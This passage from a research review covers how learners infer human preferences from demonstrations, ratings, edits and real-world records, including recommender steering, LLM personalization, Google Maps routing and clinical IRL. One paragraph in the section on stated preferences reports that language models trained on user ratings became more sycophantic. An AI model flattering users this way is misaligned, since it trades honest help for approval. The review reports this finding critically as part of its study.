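When 320 other people watched these rounds, seeing the showing group's behaviour more than doubled their odds of judging the jumps correctly. Telling them that the demonstrator was teaching made no difference. Ho and colleagues suggest this was because there were only two possible answers and the demonstrations were already so clear. Observers had to infer how the environment works rather than what the demonstrator wants, so the experiment replicates the effect of teaching but doesn't test reward inference.

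The evidence on teaching rewards is narrower than the number of papers suggests, because the 2016 paper, the 2018 observer study, Milli and Dragan's reanalysis and half of the 2020 paper all use paths from the same 58 people on one small map. Random assignment makes it fairly certain that the instruction to show changed how they moved, and because the researchers set the reward, they could check every inference against it. But the participants were acting out a reward given in the instructions, were paid two cents a point, and never found out what their partner had learned. They also thought they were teaching a person. Grid experiments like these show that untrained people can teach through their actions when asked to, but they provide little evidence about how often people do so unprompted, or how they would teach a robot that visibly misunderstood them.

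### Steering a recommender

Users of music and video services have their own reasons to influence what an algorithm learns. Suppose someone would enjoy a cat video by 1 unit but believes that watching it will fill the next five slots with cat videos worth 0.5 each, instead of a mixture worth 0.8 each. Watching would give a total of 3.5 units and skipping would give 4, so the person skips it. A learner that takes the skip literally will conclude that this person dislikes cat videos.

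Cen, Ilyas and colleagues built a music player to test whether people behave this way (*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, 2024). They recruited 750 people online and analysed data from 657. Each participant listened for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart songs. The player chose songs at random regardless of what the listener did, so differences in behaviour couldn't come from differences in the music.

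The researchers told half of the participants that they would receive personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about the tastes of the general population. Independently of this, before the second session, they told some participants that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, some that it would give more weight to listening time, and the rest nothing new. The table gives the average change in the second session, compared with people who heard nothing new or who expected no recommendations.

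| Behaviour | Told that likes matter | Told that listening time matters | Expecting recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes and dislikes | +2.9 | −3.0 | +3.6 |
| Skips within five seconds | No clear change | No clear change | +3.0 |
| Other clicks on the player | No clear change | No clear change | +6.9 |
| Average time per song | No clear change | No clear change | Roughly 20% shorter |

People who thought likes mattered rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who thought listening time mattered. Random assignment gave the two groups similar tastes, but a learner that relied on ratings would infer that the first group had much stronger opinions about music.

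Some of this could be obedience, since telling people that likes matter might sound like a request for more of them. Cen and colleagues reply that people told about listening time used fewer likes, even though their instructions didn't mention likes. They also note that neither group knew about the other's incentive. Frequent users of music services, who have more to gain from good recommendations, responded more strongly to the incentive, adding 4.7 ratings compared with 1.5 for infrequent users.

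If people rate songs strategically to get better recommendations, information about what the algorithm notices should matter most to those who expect recommendations. Cen and colleagues found no strong evidence of this. They suggest that participants already believed from experience that likes are the best way to influence an algorithm. But people with nothing personal to gain changed their ratings about as much, which could also reflect habit or a wish to help the researchers. People who expected recommendations may also have clicked more partly because they found the task more interesting.

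In a survey afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they ever try to "talk" to their algorithms or hide things from them. About 47% clearly described doing so, 28% did not, and the rest were unclear. These figures are rough, because ChatGPT classified the answers in ten separate sessions and the 47% had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. The question also gave examples, which may have prompted some people to agree.

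In individual answers, one participant reported giving a thumbs-up to a song they hated because they wanted more punk. Others avoided liking songs they enjoyed so that similar ones wouldn't take over, or used private browsing and separate accounts. One gave videos misleading likes and dislikes to stay unpredictable. The same click can therefore be an honest rating, an attempt to steer recommendations, or an attempt to mislead the system. Cen and colleagues didn't know which songs people really preferred, so the experiment can't show how wrong a learner's inferences would be, or whether steering improves recommendations.

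### Teaching an AI to be fair

People may also demonstrate how they think a machine should behave, even if they would act differently themselves. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) studied this in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, using the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split some money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. Participants responded to offers from people or from an AI, and some believed their choices would train an AI to play the game.

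According to WashU Arts & Sciences, the researchers' university, each of the five experiments had roughly 200 to 300 participants, who played for $1 to $6. Those who thought they were training an AI were more likely to hold out for a fair share, even when this cost them money. In an earlier experiment with the same game, people also gave up money to train a fair AI (Treiman, Ho and Kool, *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*).

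If someone training an AI rejects an unfair split that would give them $2, a learner that takes the choice literally will infer that avoiding the unfair split is worth more than $2 to them. But the same person might take the money in private. The private choice is better for predicting what the person will do, but the choice made during training may be a better guide to how they want an AI to treat people.

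The private choice may be hard to collect. Participants who had trained the AI kept insisting on fairness even after the researchers told them that their decisions no longer trained it, so telling people that the learner has stopped learning isn't enough to restore their ordinary behaviour.

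## Tests of inferring one user's preferences from a few examples

Training a language model by RLHF usually takes thousands of comparisons or more, and no single user will supply that many. The PRISM dataset, collected in 2023, contains 68,371 ratings of language model responses from 1,500 people, about 46 each. To predict one person's preferences, a learner has to rely mostly on other people's ratings and use the person's own ratings to infer how that person differs from the others. PEMIRL used related tasks in the same way.

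Personalization added little in the largest test with real users. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of the PRISM participants two years later. Each participant talked with four chatbots without knowing which was which. Three were versions of one small language model: the original, one trained further on everyone's PRISM ratings, and one trained on the same ratings with a short learned code for each user. The fourth was a model with no further training that had a description of the user in its prompt.

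| Chatbot | Share of first responses chosen | Rating out of 100, compared with the original | Weekly price users would pay, compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with personal codes | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Trained on pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Original | 22.0% | 0 | 0 |
| User description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

Pooled training produced three quarters of the gain in ratings. The remaining 1.5 points were statistically significant, but participants' rankings of the two trained chatbots after full conversations didn't differ significantly.

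Response length explains some of these results. Every extra 100 characters in a first response multiplied its odds of being the favourite by 1.57, and the trained versions wrote longer responses. Adjusting for length reduced the advantage of pooled training more than that of the personal codes, so the codes probably captured something besides a preference for long answers. Kirk and colleagues also suggest that the pooled version may already have been partly personal, if participants asked about the same topics as before and it had learned the preferences of people who ask about those topics.

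### A comparison as a small demonstration

Someone who chooses between two responses is a demonstrator in a decision process with one step. The prompt $x$ is the state and the responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the available actions. The Boltzmann rule that T-REX applies to ranked demonstrations therefore works here too. With $\beta=1$, it is

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\,|\,x)= \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac1{1+e^{-z}}$$

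Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor which response is best.

A comparison between two options carries at most one bit of information, so ten comparisons can distinguish at most 1,024 kinds of user. Ten are far too few to fit a neural network's parameters, but they can be enough if other people's data have already narrowed the possibilities.

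### A hidden variable for each user

One way to narrow them is to give each user a context variable $z$, as PEMIRL does for each task. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, train two networks together. An encoder $q(z|C)$ takes a set $C$ of comparisons by one user and outputs a distribution over $z$. A reward network $r(s,z)$ then scores a response $s$ for a user with that $z$. Training repeatedly picks a user, encodes a few of their comparisons, and adjusts both networks to predict another choice $y$ by the same user, between $s_A$ and $s_B$. The objective is to maximise

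$$E_{z\sim q(z|C)}\big[\log P(y\,|\,s_A,s_B,z)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|C)\,\Vert\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term favours values of $z$ that predict the user's choices. The second penalises encoder outputs that differ from the prior $p(z)$, so after a few ambiguous answers the estimate of $z$ stays close to the prior. For a new user, the learner only has to infer $z$.

All the users in the experiments were simulated. For the main language test, Poddar and colleagues started from a public dataset that scores each response separately for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. One simulated user always chose the more helpful response, and another always chose the more honest one. Given two to eight of a user's comparisons, the method correctly predicted 74.8% of new choices, while a single reward shared by all users predicted 49.8%. With four kinds of user, the figures were 61.5% and 53.5%.

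The baseline is low because the researchers removed every pair on which all users agreed. With two equally common users, a shared reward could therefore be right only half the time. The result shows that the encoder can tell the users apart, but the gain would be smaller on ordinary prompts, where people often agree.

Mistaken answers had a limited effect. The method still beat its competitors when the researchers reversed a quarter of the answers in $C$. When they reversed half, which leaves no information about the user, it did as well as the shared reward.

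### Weighted sums of shared rewards

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, assume a simpler structure. Each user's reward is a weighted sum of $J$ base rewards that all users share:

$$r_i(x,y)=\sum_{j=1}^J\lambda_i^j\,\phi^j(x,y)$$

Abbeel and Ng used the same form with features they chose by hand. Here the learner finds the base rewards $\phi^j$ from a table with a row for each user, a column for each pair of responses, and the user's choice in each cell. It fits base rewards and weights that together predict the table, much as a film service predicts missing ratings. The solution isn't unique, since doubling a base reward and halving everyone's weight on it leaves the predictions unchanged. Once the base rewards are learned, a new user only has to give enough answers to determine the weights $\lambda_i$.

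Suppose there are two base rewards, brevity and warmth, and a new user answers eight questions. In four of them, one response is a unit briefer and otherwise equal, and the user picks the briefer one three times. In the other four, one response is a unit warmer, and the user picks the warmer one once. The best fit satisfies

$$\sigma(\lambda^1)=\tfrac34,\quad \sigma(\lambda^2)=\tfrac14\qquad\Rightarrow\qquad \lambda=(\log3,\,-\log3)\approx(1.1,\,-1.1)$$

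These two numbers predict every other choice. For example, if a response is one unit briefer and two units warmer than the alternative, its advantage is $1.1-2.2=-1.1$, so the user should pick it 25% of the time.

A model can easily overfit eight answers, so Shenfeld and colleagues penalise large weights. A penalty of $\frac12\lVert\lambda\rVert^2$ would shrink the estimates in this example to 0.51 and −0.51, and raise the prediction to 38%. They also choose each question by finding the pair of responses whose predicted preference is most uncertain. With simulated users, 15 questions chosen this way were more useful than 40 random ones.

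Shenfeld and colleagues compared their method, which uses weighted rewards, with Poddar and colleagues', which uses a hidden variable. Each simulated user had two traits, such as liking concise responses. After five answers from each user, personalised responses beat unpersonalised ones 77% of the time with Shenfeld's method and 78% with Poddar's. After 20 answers, the figures were 85% and 80%.

They also recruited 28 volunteers, who each made 15 comparisons to train the learner and 15 more to test it. The volunteers preferred the personalised version of a GPT-4o response to the original 67% of the time (margin of error about ten points). This is a good result from 15 answers, especially since the base rewards came from simulated users. However, the volunteers never saw a version rewritten to suit everyone's pooled preferences, a comparison that greatly reduced the benefit of personalisation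 in *PRISM-X*.

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) combines the two approaches. It uses an encoder to infer a distribution for each user and derives the weights from that distribution. Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026), in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, consider a tutoring service that starts with no preference data. Each student asks 24 questions and, for each one, chooses between two answers in styles drawn from a set of six. The learner uses completed sessions to build a prior over students' weights, then updates it as the next student makes choices.

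In tests on simulated students, the method scored between 44 and 48 on a scale where showing two random styles scores 0 and always showing the student's two favourites scores 100. That was just over half the score of a linear rule fitted to each student with hindsight. The score includes the early questions, when the method has almost no information about the student.

### Writing samples and edits

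A comparison limits the user to two options, whereas someone who writes an email chooses among everything they could have written. Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, extract many comparisons from each writing sample by assuming that the user prefers it to anything the model writes. Their method, DITTO, has four steps:

1. Train the model briefly to imitate the user's samples.
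2. Have the model write several responses to the prompt for each sample, and pair each response with the sample.
3. Train the model to favour the sample in each pair. Some extra pairs rank later versions of the model above earlier ones.
4. Repeat from step 2 with the updated model.

With ten responses per sample, seven samples provide 70 new comparisons each round, at no further effort to the user.

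DITTO doesn't train a separate reward network, but there is a reward implicit in how training changes the model's probabilities. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model after step 1 and $\pi$ is the current one, the reward is

$$r(x,y)=\alpha\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}+c(x)$$

where $\alpha$ controls how far the model may move from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. This is the formula for a maximum entropy demonstrator's reward, adapted to a demonstrator who starts from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ instead of acting at random. The unknown $c(x)$ cancels in any comparison. For example, with $\alpha=1$, if training triples the probability of the user's email and halves that of the model's draft, the reward gap is $\log6$. The Bradley–Terry model then says that the user prefers their own email with probability $6/7$, or 86%.

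The first test used seven samples from each of 20 authors, who had written emails, blog posts or news articles. GPT-4 judged which method's output sounded more like the author, and DITTO won 77% of its comparisons, while plain imitation of the samples won 65%. Shaikh and colleagues then recruited 16 people through Twitter, many of them doctoral students experienced at writing prompts. Each supplied four emails and made 20 blind choices between emails that different methods wrote for new tasks.

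| Method | Share of contests won |
|---|---|
| DITTO | 68.8% |
| Plain imitation of the four emails | 55.5% |
| GPT-4 with the four emails in its prompt | 51.6% |
| GPT-4 with a prompt the participant wrote | 46.9% |
| GPT-4 with only the task | 27.3% |

One of the researchers also tested four demonstrations against 500 comparisons of the model's outputs. Training on the comparisons alone didn't improve the model, probably because none of the outputs resembled what this person wanted. Even when the model first imitated the demonstrations, 500 comparisons weren't enough to match DITTO. The result comes from a single person, so the number of comparisons needed to match four demonstrations could be very different for others.

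DITTO's central assumption fails when people write worse than they would like to. Someone who sends rambling emails because they don't have time to shorten them would get a model that rambles.

Edits avoid part of this problem, because the user has seen the model's draft and decided what to change. An edit also shows that the user prefers the revised text to the draft. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) infer preferences from edits without fitting a reward function. Their method, CIPHER, has a language model describe what the user seems to want, such as "bullet points". For a new document, CIPHER retrieves the descriptions from similar past documents and adds a summary of them to the prompt.

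GPT-4 played the user in the main test, with different preferences for each type of document. Across 200 documents, CIPHER reduced editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, compared with no learning. An alternative that inferred one description from all past edits increased editing by 20% for summaries. In a small check with seven people, the majority preferred CIPHER's summary to that of the best alternative in 11 of 15 cases. But they judged general quality and hadn't taught the system their own preferences.

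### Robots and changing circumstances

A robot's user may also want different things in different circumstances. A robot arm can pass over a cold stove but should keep away from a hot one. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, separate what the person cares about from how circumstances affect it. Each feature $\phi_i$, such as distance from the stove, passes through a learned function that adjusts it to the state:

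$$R(s)=\sum_i\theta_i\,\phi_i'\big(\phi_i(s),s\big)$$

Suppose the weight on stove distance is 2. With the stove on, moving the arm from 10 cm to 50 cm away might raise the adjusted feature from 0.2 to 0.9, which adds 1.4 to the reward. With the stove off, the adjusted feature is the same at both distances, so the robot gains nothing by keeping away. To learn the adjustment, the robot shows the user two situations and asks in which one it respects a particular feature better. It then learns the weights from ordinary comparisons.

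With simulated users, this method matched a standard one's accuracy using a tenth as many ordinary comparisons. Both methods first used 100 to 300 questions to learn their features, so the saving comes when several tasks use the same features.

Twelve people then taught a simulated robot how the sharpness of a utensil or the heat of the stove should affect its distance from a person or from the stove. They answered 100 questions about each feature and rated the results without knowing how many answers each version had used. They rated even the version based on 25 answers above the unadjusted feature, and the version based on 50 higher still, but 100 answers brought no clear gain over 50. Six participants wanted broadly the same thing for distance from a person, while the other six had five different preferences. A default learned from a crowd would therefore have suited about half of them.

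### Whether simulated users flatter the methods

Most of these results depend on simulated users, whose preferences often have exactly the structure that a method assumes. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) uses three common benchmarks for personalised rewards. Two build their users from scores for qualities of the response, as Poddar and colleagues did. The third builds each user from a combination of existing reward models, which gives an advantage to methods that represent users as weighted sums. In one experiment in *Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data* (2026), the same language model supplies the preferences during training and judges the results, so the learner also benefits from learning that model's quirks.

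Gains on real people's judgements can be much smaller. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) gave language models examples of one evaluator's past judgements and asked them to predict new ones. Accuracy rose from 45.2% to 48.0% for harmlessness and from 49.6% to 51.0% for helpfulness. These figures are averages over 64 set-ups, including some poor ones.

Kirk and colleagues tested simulated users by having GPT-4o play each of their participants. Given a participant's actual conversations, GPT-4o picked that person's favourite chatbot 40% of the time. When it held its own conversations instead, it did so 32% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The participants' own ratings matched their rankings only 69% of the time, so no predictor should be expected to reach 100%. The simulated users also favoured whichever chatbot came first. In their own conversations, they ranked the first one best 45% of the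 time and the last one 7%, although the order was random.

Simulated and real users had almost the same average preferences for the four chatbots, with a correlation of at least 0.98, so simulation may be enough to compare general-purpose models. But the comparison that matters most here is between the personalised and pooled versions, and the simulated users reversed their order when judging the real conversations.

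Kirk and colleagues used a fairly simple simulation, and better ones exist. Puech and colleagues checked theirs against two of the researchers, who predicted which answers the described students would prefer. The simulation's predictions matched one researcher's 74% of the time and the other's 73%, while the two researchers' predictions matched each other 70% of the time. The simulation is therefore about as good as a person at guessing what a described student wants, but the students are fictional, so they can't confirm the guesses.

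Tests with real users can also provide weak evidence. In *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), one of the researchers supplied all the human feedback while following instructions about what to prefer. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) instead uses existing records, including those of 40 people who had each compared thousands of pairs of summaries. The learner gets only 50 comparisons from each new person and has to predict the rest.

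### Stated preferences and behaviour

A learner can also recover people's stated preferences and still not give them what they want. In *PRISM-X*, explicit measures such as ratings and prices mostly agreed on a person's favourite chatbot. But the chatbot a person talked to first, or most, was their stated favourite only 30% to 39% of the time, compared with 25% for random picks.

Behaviour isn't necessarily a better guide to preferences than what users say. People may talk longest to a chatbot because it confuses them, and some users deliberately steer systems that learn from their clicks. Participants in *PRISM-X* also found explicit methods more acceptable. They rated learning from their judgements and stated wishes at 74 out of 100, and learning from personal details, chat history and similar sources at 53.

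Immediate ratings can also reward sycophancy, meaning flattery and agreement with the user. The versions trained on PRISM ratings were more sycophantic, and participants gave higher ratings to more sycophantic responses even after Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length. A learner that takes these ratings literally will infer that people want flattery. Longer studies could show whether people still want it later. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people asked language models for advice every day for five days. The study found that personalised models changed how people sought advice and shared information.

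### Users unlike the training population

Using other people's data pulls a learner's estimates for unusual users towards the average. Suppose users prefer either detailed or concise answers, and each choice matches the user's preference 80% of the time. The table gives the probability the learner assigns to a new user preferring concise answers after a run of concise choices.

| Concise choices in a row | If half of all users prefer concise answers | If 5% do |
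|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 1 | 80% | 17% |
| 2 | 94% | 46% |
| 3 | 98% | 77% |

If only 5% of users prefer concise answers, the learner will give this user detailed ones until the third choice. This is justified on average because, out of 100 new users, 19 who like detail will choose a concise answer first by mistake, while only four who like concision will choose one first. But the minority still have to answer more questions to get the same service.

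More answers don't help a user who resembles nobody in the training data. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) describes a new user as a weighted mixture of past ones. If every past user picks a colourful design between 60% and 90% of the time, no mixture can predict that a new user will pick it 10% of the time. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) reports that personalisation worked less well for users whose dominant values were in a group it calls "Personal Focus", though this could have other causes.

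Several methods try to limit the problem. The interface study asks new users the questions that best reveal which past users they resemble. *P-GenRM* (2026) groups past users into clusters, so it can supplement a new user's limited data with data from similar people instead of from everyone. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the user's context variable less influence when the evidence about them is weak. This helps keep the learner from overinterpreting a few answers, but its predictions for unusual users stay near the average for longer. DITTO needs no data from other users, although it still starts from a language model shaped by many people's preferences.

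The average may also be a better starting point than it sounds. Kirk and colleagues expected that training on people who want contradictory things would make the pooled version worse for each of them, but found no sign of this. However, their result is an average over participants, and the original PRISM sample was disproportionately white, Western and English-speaking. If the pooled version served a small group badly, that would hardly have changed the average.

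## Rewards inferred from records of real decisions

Nobody assigned a reward to the taxi drivers, doctors and business owners whose decisions are recorded, so there is no correct reward to compare an inferred one with. The easiest check is whether the inferred reward predicts decisions the learner hasn't seen, but a wrong reward can pass it. Researchers can also check whether the reward still predicts behaviour after circumstances change, and whether it makes sense to people who know the field.

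### Taxi drivers and Google Maps

Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. Each road segment was a state and each turn at a junction an action, which gave over 300,000 states. They discarded about 30% of the trips as too short, too roundabout or too noisy. They inferred a reward from a fifth of the rest and tested it on the other 7,403 trips. The reward's 22 features counted miles by type of road and turns by type. Each method they compared had to predict the route of a test trip from its start and end.

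| Method | Average share of the distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Margin method | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Boltzmann model, best route | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Most of this accuracy comes from knowing the roads and assuming that drivers are in a hurry. Inferring their preferences added about six percentage points. Discarding roundabout trips also removed some of the least efficient driving from the data.

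In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023) applied IRL to a worldwide road network with 200 million states, using 110 million training trips. Maximum entropy IRL is slow at this scale because it has to consider every possible route to each destination. Their method, RHIP, considers every continuation for the first $H$ steps away from the driver's route and assumes the single best route after that. With $H=0$ it is a margin method, with $H=1$ it is Ramachandran and Amir's model, and with no limit on $H$ it is maximum entropy IRL. With $H=10$, RHIP made the best predictions and trained 70% faster than maximum entropy IRL. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may also plan the next steps in detail and later ones roughly.

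Worldwide, the predicted route matched the driven one exactly on 49.6% of trips, compared with 42.8% for travel times plus hand-tuned penalties, a relative gain of about 16%. The average overlap between the two routes rose less, from 69% to 72%. For scooters and other two-wheelers, which the researchers tested only in selected cities, exact matches rose from 44.8% to 55.6%.

The choice among probabilistic IRL methods made little difference. In the test cities, three of them matched between 49.9% and 50.3% of car trips when they used the same kind of reward. Giving every road segment its own adjustable number mattered more, raising RHIP's figure from 46.3% to 50.3%. A reward with 360 million such numbers partly records where people drive. In Nottingham, for example, the map data marked a road as private because of a gate that almost never closes, and the learner gave that segment a large bonus.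 The bonus corrects an error in the map and doesn't reflect drivers' tastes. If the gate started closing, the learner would keep sending people there until it had been trained on enough new trips.

The training trips came from people using navigation, so some trips may show the route the app suggested instead of the one the driver would have chosen alone.

A reward is also more practical than a policy for route planning. Barnes (2023), in *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps*, explains that Google can compute the reward of every segment once, store it, and run a fast route search for each request. A learned policy would need different behaviour for every destination. Barnes also reports improvements in live experiments with users but gives no figures.

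*A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling* (2022) cites other transport studies that used IRL for ride-hailing and food delivery. In August 2026, Rawat and Rust still described the Google Maps study as the largest published application of IRL that they knew of.

### Patients with different needs

The right goal in medical treatment can depend on the patient, a problem that is less serious in driving records. For example, the blood pressure below which organs suffer damage differs between groups of patients. A learner that pools all the medical records will infer an average goal that may suit few patients.

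Belogolovsky, Korsunsky and colleagues (2019), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs*, let the reward depend on fixed characteristics such as age and weight. Unlike the hidden context variables in PEMIRL, these characteristics are in the record. If $c$ lists them and $\phi(s)$ lists the features of the patient's condition, the reward is

$$R_c(s)=c^\top W\,\phi(s)$$

where $W$ is a table of weights that the learner has to find. Suppose $c$ says how closely a patient resembles each of two types, and stable blood pressure is worth 2 for the first type and 4 for the second. The learner can then give it a value of 3 for a patient halfway between them, even if it has never seen such a patient.

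To find $W$, the learner minimises

$$\text{Loss}(W)=E_c\Big[\max_\pi\ c^\top W\,(\mu_c^\pi-\mu_c^*)\Big]$$

Here $\mu_c^*$ denotes the feature totals that the doctors' treatment produces for patients with characteristics $c$, and $\mu_c^\pi$ denotes the totals under another policy. The loss measures how far the doctors fall short of the best possible treatment under the inferred reward. It is zero if their treatment is optimal for every patient, but also if the reward is zero everywhere, which the learner has to rule out. The loss is convex, so a search can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't global, and the learner can make progress with a single demonstration per patient type.

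Belogolovsky and colleagues tested the approach in a treatment environment built from records of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The inferred reward generalized to new kinds of patients better than copying the doctors' actions did. The method assumes that the doctors treated every patient optimally and that the records contain every patient characteristic that affected their goals.

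### What the doctor saw and the record omits

Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) study incomplete records in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In their example, doctors give treatment A to the 25% of patients who have low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else, but the dataset leaves out blood pressure. Ordinary IRL then infers that B is better and that doctors make a mistake a quarter of the time, although doctors who never make a mistake would produce the same data.

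Benac and colleagues assume that the doctors are close to optimal and measure how much missing information that assumption requires. Their method gives each hospital stay $n$ its own adjustment to a shared reward $\bar r$:

$$r_n(x,a)=\bar r(x,a)+\sum_{k}\kappa(x,\mu_k)\,z_{n,k,a}$$

Here $x$ is the recorded state and $a$ the treatment. The function $\kappa$ is 1 when $x$ is at the reference point $\mu_k$ and falls towards zero further away, so each adjustment $z_{n,k,a}$ makes treatment $a$ more or less attractive in states near $\mu_k$. The learner first fits $\bar r$ with every adjustment set to zero. It then holds $\bar r$ fixed and searches for small adjustments that make the recorded treatments likely. The average total size of a stay's adjustments measures the missing information.

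In the blood pressure example with $\beta=1$, the shared reward favours B by $\log 3$, or about 1.1, because 75% of patients receive it. To make the recorded treatment 95% likely, the reward must be adjusted by 4.0 for a patient who received A and by 1.8 for one who received B, or 2.4 averaged across patients. If the record included blood pressure, the shared reward could explain every choice and the adjustments could be close to zero.

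In simulated navigation tasks, the measure followed the amount of hidden information rather than the number of decisions it affected. The average size was 1.2 when one hidden fact determined whether the demonstrator turned left or right, 1.1 when one hidden fact determined two turns, and 2.7 when two independent hidden facts determined one turn each.

The main clinical test used 1,684 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital by patients with dangerously low blood pressure. Every hour, doctors gave fluids, a drug that raises blood pressure, both or neither. Benac and colleagues hid some of the recorded variables from the learner to see how the measure changed.

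| What the learner saw | Treatments matched, shared reward only | Treatments matched, with adjustments | Average size of adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |
| Time and weakly predictive variables | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Time and all 14 clinical variables | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |

Adding uninformative variables barely changed the size, while adding the informative ones more than halved it. This is good evidence that the measure responds to information relevant to the doctors' decisions.

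The match rates of around 90% are much less informative, because they measure how well the adjustments fit decisions the learner was trained on. With 30 reference points and four possible treatments, each stay has 120 adjustable numbers to fit an average of about 59 recorded decisions. The penalty keeps most of these numbers small, but even a learner given only the time could match 90% of the treatments.

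The remaining 5.63 may reflect things that doctors noticed at the bedside, or it may reflect mistakes. A doctor who gives too much fluid out of habit produces the same record as one who has an unrecorded reason to give it, and the method attributes both to missing information. Telling them apart would take evidence from outside the dataset, such as written notes or interviews.

### Beliefs and preferences in economics

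Dynamic discrete choice treats unrecorded reasons as payoffs that only the decision-maker sees. McFadden's work from 1973 used such payoffs to model single choices, and Rust extended the approach to sequences of decisions in 1987, in a study of when to replace bus engines. Estimation usually has three steps:

1. Estimate from the records how each action changes the state, such as how quickly engines wear out.
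2. For a candidate reward, solve the soft Bellman equation and calculate how likely each recorded choice was.
3. Adjust the reward and repeat step 2 until the recorded choices are as likely as possible.

Hotz and Miller showed in 1993 that researchers can estimate rewards from the observed log-odds of the choices instead of solving the Bellman equation again for every candidate reward function. This saves computation but makes the estimates less precise.

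The first step also lets economists separate beliefs from preferences. They usually assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs about what will happen match what happens on average. They can then estimate beliefs from the recorded outcomes and use the choices to infer only the reward. Researchers often fix the discount factor in advance too. If people's beliefs are wrong, the error ends up in the estimated reward. A manager who overestimates the risk of a breakdown and replaces engines early will appear to dislike breakdowns more than she does. Rawat and Rust point out that newer methods that skip the first step still rely on rational expectations.

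Researchers can also assume the reward and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study of professional tennis that assumed servers want to win the game and inferred how they thought serve direction affected their chances. The study attributed their poor choices to distorted beliefs. This works in tennis because the goal is known, but researchers studying doctors usually want to learn the doctors' goals as well.

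### Two normalisations and a change of policy

Even with correct beliefs and a known discount factor, the records determine the reward only up to potential shaping. Economists usually choose among the remaining candidates by fixing the reward of an anchor action. Kang correctly calls this a normalisation and not a restriction, because a model with an anchor can still fit any pattern of choices. Rawat and Rust are also right to call it "far from innocuous", because a wrong anchor can lead to wrong predictions about new circumstances.

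Suppose shop owners decide each year whether to stay open or sell, and 10% of them sell. Selling earns $K$ once and ends the problem. Staying open earns a profit of $r$ for the year. With $\beta=1$ and a discount factor of 0.9, the value of owning a shop satisfies

$$V=\log\big(e^{K}+e^{\,r+0.9V}\big)$$

and the probability of selling is $e^{K-V}$. Setting this to 0.1 gives $V=K+2.30$. The probability of staying open is $e^{r+0.9V-V}$, and setting this to 0.9 gives

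$$r=0.1V+\log0.9=0.1K+0.12$$

The records therefore determine the profit only once the researcher has chosen a sale value $K$. A researcher who sets $K=0$ by convention infers a profit of 0.12, while one who sets $K=10$ infers 1.12. Both models fit the records perfectly, because an owner who could sell for more must also earn more to be equally reluctant to sell.

Now the city considers two changes. One is a yearly tax of 0.5 on open shops. The other is to stop maintaining a flood wall, so that an open shop has a 10% chance each year of being destroyed without compensation. The flood risk reduces the weight on next year's value from 0.9 to 0.81.

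| | Sale value set to 0 | Sale value set to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred yearly profit | 0.12 | 1.12 |
| Owners who sell each year now | 10% | 10% |
| Predicted after the tax | 38% | 38% |
| Predicted without the flood wall | 18% | 58% |

The two models agree about the tax for the same reason that the traveller's three rewards agreed about the toll. They disagree about the flood wall because owners in the second model have a valuable property and want to sell before they lose it. No number of past decisions would show which prediction is right, but the shops' sale prices would. An anchor is much safer when it comes from outside information like these prices. In the bus-engine study, the anchor was engine replacement, whose cost was part of the model from the start.

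### Checking predictions against experiments

Held-out records can show that a learner has learned how people behave under present conditions, but they can't distinguish between the two shop models, which make identical predictions until conditions change. A field experiment is a stronger test because researchers change people's circumstances and record what they do.

Rawat and Rust cite two studies, from 2006 and 2026, in which researchers estimated a model from a control group and accurately predicted how the treatment group's behaviour would differ. In the 2026 study, Lee and colleagues applied adversarial IRL to records of people reading serialised fiction, and included the text of each chapter in the state. They anchored the rewards by setting them to zero once a reader gives up on a story. They also used the inferred rewards to compare pricing plans, and concluded that publishers would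 earn more by charging for the most engaging episodes and leaving weaker ones free, so that readers don't give up before reaching the better ones.

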